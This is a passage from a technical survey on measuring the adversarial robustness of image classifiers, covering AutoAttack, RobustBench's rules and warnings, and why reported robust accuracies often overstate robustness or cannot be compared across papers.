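| Demonstration model before the adaptive attack, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues | 62% | 48% |
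| Demonstration model after the corrected attack | 11% | 14% |
| Stronger ResNet-152 model under Fort's own adaptive attack | not reported | over 20% |

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack stays within its perturbation budget, so claimed breaks need checking as much as claimed defences. Here, one line of code can check this by comparing each returned image with the original.

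Fort objects that the attackers used a weaker demonstration model, and calls the remaining robustness non-trivial. That description is fair, since ordinary networks have no robustness at this budget. But Fort's own preliminary figure is less than half of the original claim and about half of what adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-100. A better attack could lower it further.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks are not failures of the model. At a lecture in Lausanne, the audience saw attacked photographs of a house and the sea, with a short list of classes to choose from. They mostly chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where attacks had made 7.3% of the test images invalid. This effect may explain some of the drop of nearly 30 points, but two hand-picked images are not enough evidence that it explains all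 of it.

### Pairing a robust network with an accurate one

Ensembles work better when at least one member is already robust. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one that is very accurate on clean images and has no robustness. The aim is to recover clean accuracy while losing as little robust accuracy as possible. If $p_{\text{std}}$ and $p_{\text{rob}}$ are the two networks' class probabilities, the mixture is

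$$(1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha\, p_{\text{rob}}(x), \qquad \alpha \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the robust network has weight $\alpha = 0.6$ in the mixture, and an attacker has made the ordinary network give a cat image a 100% probability of being a dog. If the robust network gives 90% for cat and 5% for dog, the mixture gives 54% for cat and 43% for dog, so the attack fails. If the robust network gives only 40% for cat and 35% for dog, the mixture gives 61% for dog, so the attack succeeds. In general, the mixture keeps the robust network's answer if that answer's probability exceeds the next class's by at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, whatever the ordinary network outputs.

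The method works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. The ordinary network therefore mostly overrules the robust network's wrong answers. Bai and colleagues increase this difference in confidence by passing the robust network's scores through a simple function that shrinks small leads and enlarges big ones. The function has three adjustable numbers, which they choose with a quick search, without any training. An earlier method, adaptive smoothing, trains a small extra network to help set the mixture.

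| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust member of MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust member of adaptive smoothing (probable) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust member of both | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
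| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust member of MixedNUTS | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy over its robust member and loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing gains 2.0 and loses 2.6, if its robust member is the network of Wang and colleagues, as the description on RobustBench suggests. MixedNUTS gains the most clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, where adversarial training reduces it most. No mixture is more robust than its robust member.

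These figures are more believable than most in this section. Bai and colleagues turn the ordinary network's output into a plain choice of label, which has no useful gradient, so running AutoAttack directly on the system could give misleading results. They therefore computed gradients on a smooth substitute that mostly bypasses their own score function. Without the bypass, the CIFAR-100 model scored 42.97% instead of 41.80%, and the gradient-free Square Attack found 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed, compared with none when the bypass was used.

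The design also makes this result plausible. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues set the mixture to keep at least 98.5% of the robust accuracy of its robust member. That would be 70.0%, and they measured 69.71%.

Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one means running a second network at prediction time, which on CIFAR-10 requires almost twice as many parameters and about 25% more computation. As of April 2026, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing were the two highest-placed ensembles on the CIFAR-10 ranking. But a single vision transformer by Wu and colleagues beats both on clean and robust accuracy, with reported scores of 95.76% and 74.97%. It could serve as the robust member of a new mixture, but its clean accuracy is already so high that an ordinary network would improve it less.

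## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

The ranking that lists MixedNUTS uses AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. Before AutoAttack appeared in 2020, each team chose its own attack, step size and number of steps. A weak choice made a defence look more robust than it was, and readers could rarely tell this from the paper.

The 2019 checklist helped developers notice weak tests, but using it well took skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. They built AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune the test for each new defence.

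The RobustBench paper by Croce and colleagues reviews other problems with earlier common tests. The website RobustML relied on outsiders to submit attacks on published defences, and few did. DEEPSEC, a benchmark of many attacks and defences, averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst case. Two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, had closing dates and so did not test later defences.

### A PGD attack that sets its own step size

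Ordinary PGD changes each colour value by the same amount at every step. Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stops rising after a few steps, and that the best step size differs from model to model. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, or 16 levels at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so that it can search the whole allowed region. It then checks its progress at fixed points, which for a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either of these is true:

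- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The highest loss so far has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change at that check.

After halving the step size, the attack goes back to the best image it has found and continues from there. It also keeps some of its previous direction. If $z_{k+1}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the new image is

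$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})$$

followed by projection back into the budget. Suppose a colour value has just moved from 118 to 120, and the ordinary step would take it to 124. It moves to 120 + 3 + 0.5, or 123.5.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss lowered Auto-PGD's average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

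### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Cross-entropy fails when a network's scores are extreme, as the ballot networks showed, and multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to make them so. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - s}{h_1 - h_3}$$

Here $s$ is the score of the correct class, $m$ is the highest score of any other class, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If an image of a cat scores 300 for cat, 100 for dog and 0 for car, the loss is −200/300, or −0.67. Dividing every score by 100 gives 3, 1 and 0, and the loss is still −0.67. The denominator uses the third-highest score because the gap between the top two equals $s - m$ for every correctly classified image, which would make the loss −1 for all of them.

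AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a targeted form of DLR, each time aiming at a different wrong class. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted DLR attack left 48.41% accuracy and the targeted one left 35.93%. The targeted formula uses the fourth-highest class score, so it needs at least four classes and could not be used to test the two-class ballot networks.

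### The boundary attack and the random search

The other two attacks already existed. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and steps towards it, and succeeds only if the final change is within the budget. FAB uses gradients of the scores instead of a loss function, so extreme scores weaken it less than they weaken attacks that use cross-entropy.

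Square Attack, which needs no gradients, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps each change that brings the model closer to a mistake. AutoAttack gives it 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed to fool the model. An image on which every attack fails goes through 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 random queries, so robust models take longest to test.

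### What each attack finds

The suite needs several attacks because a single attack can fail on some models. The figures are accuracies under each attack alone and under all four combined, where an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
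| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| JARN, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
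| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

The cross-entropy attack barely affects the Max-Mahalanobis network, whose scores are extreme, but DLR and FAB fool it on every image. FAB leaves the k-winners-take-all network's clean accuracy of 79.28% unchanged, because the network's output jumps suddenly and FAB's approximation of the boundary as flat is useless. Square Attack is the strongest on that network. It was also the strongest, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, although it was usually the weakest on CIFAR-10.

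Attacks with similar scores can still succeed on different images. The bilateral network's accuracy is 31.19% under FAB alone but 29.35% under the four attacks together, so the other three succeeded on 184 test images where FAB had failed.

DLR was the most dependable single attack. A model's accuracy under DLR was never more than 12 points higher than under the best attack on that model. This gap reached 59 points for FAB, about 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

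### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from recent papers. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained the models with the developers' code. For 48 of the models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The largest drop was from 64.25% to zero, for an MNIST defence.

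The exception was the local linearisation network, where the two figures almost matched. Qin and colleagues had tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

Some of the drops were large enough to reverse the order of the defences. The two highest robust accuracies that developers had reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were 68.7%, for Adversarial Interpolation, and 66.9%, for a second bilateral model. Under AutoAttack, these fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, both below the 44.04% that the network Mądry and colleagues had published years earlier scored on the same test.

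Croce and Hein also tested six randomised models, including published ME-Net and JEM models, averaging 20 gradients at each attack step. They left out the FAB attack because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the misclassification. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. The accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 52.8% to 26.3%, measured on 1,000 images.

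Croce and Hein do not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. They recommend it as the minimum test for any new defence.

### RobustBench: what it accepts and how it warns

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models and publishes the results. Its team runs the test independently of the developers, who must have a public paper and share the trained model. To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

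- **Non-zero gradients in general.** A model that rounds its inputs would stop the gradient attacks without becoming more robust.
- **No randomness.** A random model may answer differently each time, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Standard attacks on such models are often too weak.
- **No optimisation loop inside the model.** Some defences search for a cleaner version of the image before classifying it. Backpropagating through such a search is very difficult or very expensive.

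These rules exclude diffusion purification, randomised ensembles and most other defences that need a custom attack. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the ranking, but they preferred reliable figures to a complete list. They say they will relax the rules if someone finds a dependable standard test for the excluded types. The top of the leaderboard therefore shows only the best result among defences that suit AutoAttack.

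AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all three conditions. Croce and colleagues saw this with the k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when Square Attack ran after the gradient attacks. A black-box attack beating white-box attacks is one of the warning signs of masked gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 images in a test set of 10,000, and RobustBench marks the model's entry as potentially unreliable.

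The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the worst case over AutoAttack and any other attack that someone has run on the model. The leaderboard ranks models by this figure.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is an operation that developers insert into a trained network without retraining it. Write $\mu$ for the average value of one of the network's internal features, and $t$ for a small threshold. The operation replaces a value $a$ with

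$$m(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le t \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With an average of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, MeanSparse changes a value of 0.57 to 0.50 and leaves a value of 0.63 unchanged. The reasoning is that small variations around the average contribute little to a correct answer but account for much of an attacker's influence. Adding MeanSparse to Bartoldson's largest network indeed lowers clean accuracy only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.60% on RobustBench.

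The operation also makes the gradient zero for every value near the average, as rounding does. It affects only some features at a time, so the network as a whole still has a gradient and meets the leaderboard's conditions. An attacker can use BPDA to pass the gradient through the operation as if it were not there. RobustBench reports the result for Auto-PGD, with both losses, on two CIFAR-10 networks, and its CIFAR-100 ranking has a third case.

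| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson), CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% (+1.57) | 73.10% (−0.61) |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% (+1.01) | 68.94% (−2.13) |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang), CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% (+2.11) | 42.25% (−0.42) |

In all three cases, an apparent gain becomes a loss. None of the three entries has the leaderboard's warning, which depends on Square Attack finding images that the gradient attacks missed. Evidently it found too few here.

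The losses are less certain than the disappearance of the gains, because the original networks may not have been attacked as hard, and a stronger attack might lower their accuracy too. However, a later attack, MALT, lowered the original CIFAR-100 network's accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%. For another 11 adversarially trained networks on the CIFAR-10 ranking, an extra attack lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.01 to 0.13 points. The original networks would have to fall further than that to erase even the smallest of the three losses. MeanSparse therefore probably makes these networks slightly weaker, and there is no good evidence that it makes them stronger.

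*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July comparison of clean accuracies, still uses the AutoAttack figure of 75.28% and calls the MeanSparse version of Bartoldson's network the most robust CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench ranks that version second, behind the network without MeanSparse.

### The stable neural ODE

A neural ODE replaces some of a network's layers with a differential equation. The features $z$ from the earlier layers are the starting point, and they change over time according to $dz/dt = g(z)$, where $g$ is learned. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang and Ding, 2021) trains the equation to have stable resting points, so that features starting near one flow towards it.

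A single feature that follows $dz/dt = -(z - 3)$ settles at 3. If an attacker moves its starting value from 3 to 3.4, the difference shrinks to $0.4 \times e^{-5}$, or about 0.003, after five units of time. Small changes disappear in this way, but a large enough change sends a model's features towards a different resting point, possibly one for the wrong class. The equation also shrinks gradients by the same factor, about 150, as they pass back to the image, which may have hindered AutoAttack.

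Kang and Ding's method can go on top of any network. The version on RobustBench uses an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues, with these results:

| CIFAR-10 model, at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| With the stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

AutoAttack measures a gain of 4.7 points for the defence, but the best known figure is a loss of 2.4 points. Running Auto-PGD on the original network and testing the resulting images on the defended one was enough to find the difference. RobustBench marks this entry as potentially unreliable. The same test can be run on any defence that builds on a public network, since an attacker can download the original too.

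### How far to trust a standard score

Two teams that run AutoAttack on the same network get nearly the same result, and neither can weaken the test by choosing a bad step size. Users don't need to know how a defence works or adapt the attack to it. Used this way in 2020, AutoAttack exposed 13 large overestimates of robustness that the developers' own tests had missed.

AutoAttack can still be run badly, because it uses whatever gradient the model's code returns. The SABRE paper ran it on code that returned the wrong gradient. The DiffPure paper ran it with inexact gradients and reported accuracy far higher than the defence kept under later attacks.

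For models that do suit AutoAttack, its error depends strongly on the kind of model. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking of April 2026 has 98 defended models, and for 16 of them the best known accuracy is below the AutoAttack figure. Eleven of the 16 are the adversarially trained networks with drops of at most 0.13 points. The other five all contain an unusual component:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Drop |
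|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 |

The other 82 models have the same figure in both columns, but in many cases this may only mean that nobody has tried a different attack. Still, a one-point lead under AutoAttack is fairly good evidence of greater robustness when both networks had ordinary adversarial training, because the likely error is much smaller than the lead. It is poor evidence when one of the networks has an added operation.

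Developers can also adapt to a fixed test, even unintentionally. Suppose a developer tries ten equally robust versions of a new component and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score. AutoAttack overestimates that version most. The more often developers do this, the less reliably the score measures robustness, and the test can't correct for this because everyone knows its four attacks in advance. Croce and colleagues foresaw the problem and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

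Some adaptive tests take little more work than running AutoAttack. The test that overturned the MeanSparse result was Auto-PGD with one gradient replaced, and the test for the neural ODE was Auto-PGD on a different network. Developers who add a component to an existing robust network could run both tests before publishing. A lower score would spare other researchers from having to run them, though an unchanged score would not prove that the component works.

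### Later suites and comparisons of attacks

Researchers still use plain PGD to compare models, and it can put them in the wrong order. Reznik and colleagues tested robust ImageNet models at 4/255 with 100-step PGD and with AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images. Accuracy was roughly 2 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack. Because the difference varied between models, a WideResNet-50-2 beat a small vision transformer under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lost to it under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The 0.7-point lead is too small to settle which model is better with 1,000 images, but the 2.4-point lead the other way under PGD was clearly misleading.

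Other papers shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which it describes as much less effective than the other attacks, and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images. Its figures are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. Leaving out FAB makes almost no difference on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it would be riskier on models like the bilateral model, where FAB was the strongest attack.

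*Auto-ART* adds an automatic check for masked gradients, which AutoAttack handles only through its Square Attack warning. The check uses FOSC, which measures how far an attack is from converging and which Li and colleagues used to monitor TRADES. It detected masking in 11 of 12 setups known to have it. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be between 64% and 100%, and future defences may mask gradients in new ways.

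*Auto-ART* also includes RDI, a quick score for screening models before attacking them, which makes testing about 30 times faster. On ten models from the leaderboard, RDI's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack's, where 1 means the same order, so the two disagreed on about four of the 45 possible pairs of models. A score that reproduces AutoAttack's ranking saves time, but it will also reproduce AutoAttack's mistakes.

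Other budgets need their own suites. A pixel-sparse attack may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The usual combined test is Sparse-AutoAttack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) compared it with a new attack on standard and robust networks, giving each attack 10,000 steps or queries. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases where Sparse-AutoAttack failed, and Sparse-AutoAttack succeeded in 263 cases where the new attack failed. On four robust ImageNet models, the counts were 90 and 60. The new attack is stronger on average, but using it alone would miss hundreds of adversarial examples, so a tester should run both and combine the results image by image.

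### An ageing leaderboard

RobustBench's founders promised to replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently beat it with similar computation, but AutoAttack was still the standard as of mid-2026. The models on the ranking have hardly changed either. In April 2026, the newest CIFAR-10 entries came from papers published in 2024. Bunzel counted 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100 in July, the same numbers as in April. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed the last change to the project's code as 31 March that year.

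Equal counts don't rule out corrections to existing entries, and new models may have appeared since July. A defence missing from the ranking is not necessarily weaker than those on it. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues would have ranked first in April if RobustBench had listed it.

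## Why numbers from different papers often cannot be compared

Even when papers use the same attack suite, their figures can differ for other reasons. Three teams each trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reported a robust accuracy of 48.51%, *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported 46.33%, and *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) reported 45.83%.

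Differences of this size can be as large as the gain from a new method. After each epoch, Liu's team mixed the network's parameters with those from the epoch before. Their method scored 48.80%, which is 2.5 points above their own baseline but only 0.3 above Pang's. That score is also just below the 48.84% that Mahdi and colleagues measured for TRADES, a 2019 method that scored 48.04% in Liu's tests.

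### A budget of 0.031 or 8/255

Some teams round the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, to 0.031, which lets an attacker change each colour value by 7.9 levels instead of 8. Mahdi and colleagues trained and tested TRADES at two budgets, and it scored 48.84% at 8/255 and 32.77% at 12/255. That is a drop of about 4 points per level, so the rounding should raise a score by about 0.4 points.

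Pang and colleagues trained seven versions of TRADES with budgets of both 0.031 and 8/255. The smaller budget gave scores about 0.3 points higher on average, with differences ranging from 0.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Some of that spread is chance, but the average agrees with the estimate.

A few tenths of a point can change the order of a leaderboard. RobustBench marks seven of its 98 defended CIFAR-10 models as tested with a perturbation budget of 0.031 instead of the full 8/255 (about 0.0314). Four of them are in places 63 to 69, where all the scores lie within 0.73 points of each other. The model in 63rd place leads the one in 64th by 0.06 points, but it was tested at 0.031 and the other at 8/255.

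Rounding 8/255 to 0.031 would matter more if testers required the altered image to be an ordinary image file, which stores pixel values as whole numbers. A budget of 0.031 would then allow each value to change by at most 7, while 8/255 would allow 8.

### Steps, restarts and losses

The choice of attack can reverse a ranking of defences. Mahdi and colleagues tested the same ResNet-18 networks with three attacks. The first two are 40-step PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on the difference between two class scores.

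| Method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score difference | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 51.72% | 49.90% | 48.84% |
| MART | 52.71% | 48.84% | 47.22% |
| MemLoss with TRADES | 52.97% | 50.89% | 49.79% |

MART leads TRADES by 1.0 point in the first column but trails it by 1.1 and 1.6 points in the other two. A paper that used only the first attack would rank MART above TRADES, even though MART is the weaker method.

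Running the same attack for longer doesn't always make it much stronger. On one MemLoss network, going from 40 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by 0.13 points, and going from one restart to 20 lowered it by 0.41. These small drops show that PGD with cross-entropy had converged, and Mahdi and colleagues took them as a sign that the attack was close to its full effect. But on the main MemLoss network, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.2 points more than PGD with cross-entropy did.

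Even two programs for the same attack can give different results. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice and colleagues) compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES. The TRADES network had 56.6% accuracy under the PGD attack in its developers' paper and 55.0% under Rice and colleagues' slightly more effective version. With that version, the lead of ordinary adversarial training with early stopping over TRADES grew from 1.1 to 1.8 points.

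A weak test can also fail to show that a training shortcut reduces robustness. Pang and colleagues tried stopping the training attack once it had succeeded. In one setting, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56% and accuracy under ten-step PGD barely moved, from 53.58% to 53.22%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, the stronger test, fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

### More images and bigger networks

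Rebuffi and colleagues trained four networks of different sizes with a million synthetic images, and RobustBench lists all four:

| Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.58% |

One team trained all the networks with the same number of added images, yet their scores differ by up to 7.9 points. Many papers that propose a training method test it on a ResNet-18, because large networks take a long time to train. Their figures can't be used to judge whether the method beats a record set on a WideResNet-70-16.

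Extra images can outweigh size. Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% with added photographs, while their much larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% without them.

The phrase "without extra data" is ambiguous. RobustBench counts synthetic images as no extra data, presumably because the generator learned only from the dataset's own training images. Gowal's network, which scored 57.14% with no added images, is therefore in the same category as Bartoldson's, which scored 73.71% with 300 million synthetic ones.

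### Weight decay and other training settings

Developers also choose many settings that have nothing to do with their defence. Pang and colleagues collected the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. The methods trained for 30 to 300 epochs with batch sizes from 32 to 256, and only two stopped training early to avoid robust overfitting.

The setting that mattered most was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. The 21 methods used three different values. Pang and colleagues trained two WideResNets with each value, using ordinary adversarial training, and tested them with AutoAttack:

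| Weight decay | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, robust | WideResNet-34-20, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | 47.58% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 53.26% |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 5.8 points of robust accuracy to the smaller network, while doubling the network's width added 0.3 to 1.2 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tuned weight decay on unaltered images would have had no reason to prefer one value to another.

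Whether TRADES beats ordinary adversarial training can depend on the weight decay each paper used. On the smaller network, at 8/255, TRADES scored 50.94% with a weight decay of 0.0002 and 53.83% with 0.0005. When both methods use the same value, TRADES leads by 2.2 percentage points at 0.0002 and by 1.6 at 0.0005. But the TRADES paper used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for ordinary adversarial training. With those settings, ordinary adversarial training leads by 1.3 points.

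Two methods for speeding up adversarial training swap places in robustness when both use the same network and weight decay. "Fast is better than free" scores 1.7 points higher than "Adversarial Training for Free!" on RobustBench, but the two entries use different networks. When Pang and colleagues trained both methods on a WideResNet-34-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, the free method scored 45.66% and the fast one 44.06%. These scores don't measure training speed, which was the main point of both papers.

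Other training settings can lower accuracy under attack by as much. On the WideResNet-34-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without adjusting the learning rate cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the loss. On a ResNet-18, replacing the usual optimiser with Adam, a common alternative, cut AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%.

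All of these experiments used CIFAR-10 without added images, and Pang and colleagues warn that the best values may differ elsewhere. A baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, because a table that copies its baselines from older papers mixes the effect of the method with the effect of five years of better settings.

### When training stops, and who chooses the checkpoint

Adversarially trained networks often lose robustness late in training, so a method's score depends on when its developers stop. Liu and colleagues report AutoAttack figures for both the best checkpoint, which is the saved version of a network with the highest accuracy under PGD, and the last one:

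| Method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.33% | 41.36% |
| TRADES | 48.04% | 46.80% |
| CFA | 48.40% | 47.74% |
| Liu and colleagues | 48.80% | 47.97% |

The new method's gain over ordinary adversarial training is 2.5 points at the best checkpoint and 6.6 at the last one. Both figures are correct, but the larger one mostly reflects reduced overfitting, which early stopping alone would have achieved.

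A careless comparison can also set one method's result from early in training against another's from the end. Rice and colleagues found that the published TRADES result relied on an early checkpoint. When they let TRADES run to the end, its accuracy under PGD fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. On ImageNet, continuing to train a public robust model lowered its accuracy at 4/255 from 37.3% to 14.5%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* found that the stopping point matters much less when 20 million synthetic images are added, so the problem mainly affects methods that train on the original dataset alone.

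Developers also should not use the test images to choose which checkpoint to report, because the highest score on those images is partly luck. Mahdi and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy under 20-step PGD on the test set. They did this for every method they compared, so their ranking of the methods is less affected than the accuracy figures.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test-set score usually introduces only a small bias. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and used them to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The bias can be much larger when accuracy fluctuates during training. With 500,000 added photographs, their network's robust accuracy averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, while its best epoch reached 59.8%.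 Developers who report the best epoch need to show that they would also have chosen it using a separate set of images.

### How much of a gain is chance?

A test set is a sample of the images a model might see. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ images, the measured accuracy typically misses the true value by one standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000 images. The measured accuracy lies within two standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

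Reznik and colleagues report accuracy under AutoAttack for robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images, including 60.1% for a ConvNeXt-L and 62.3% for a Swin-L. The gap is 2.2 points, about one standard error for the difference between two independent tests on that many images, so the figures alone are weak evidence that the Swin-L is more robust.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Liu's method beat CFA, the best of the older methods in the comparison, by 0.40 points, or 40 images out of 10,000. The standard error of the difference is 0.71 points if we treat the two tests as independent, so more than half the time, two equally robust networks would differ by at least 0.40 points.

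But the tests are not independent, because both networks face the same images. Some photographs are easy for every robust network and some are hard for all of them, and neither kind tells us which network is better. McNemar's test therefore counts only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are $d$ of these and the networks are equally robust, the two counts should differ by about $\sqrt{d}$. Liu's 40 extra images could have come about in different ways:

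| Images that only one network gets right | How they divide | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,520 to 2,480 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 520 to 480 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 170 to 130 | 2.3 |

The first row shows what we would expect if the two networks' mistakes were unrelated, and it matches the independent calculation. In the last row, the same 0.40-point lead would be fairly good evidence of a difference. The lead exceeds two standard errors only if the networks disagree on fewer than 400 images. Liu and colleagues don't report how many images the networks disagree on, but anyone who has both networks could count them.

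A paired test still compares two particular networks, not two training methods. Retraining the same network from a different random start changes its robust accuracy slightly, and with TRADES on CIFAR-100 the change can be large. Only repeated training can measure this variation. Zhong, for instance, reports the mean and standard deviation over three runs when comparing new adversarial losses with TRADES.

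Results on several datasets also help in judging whether a small gain is real. Liu's method leads CFA by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and it also leads on a larger network. The method is probably a small improvement over CFA as Liu's team trained it, though the CIFAR-10 result adds little to the evidence.

### Clean accuracy needs a baseline too

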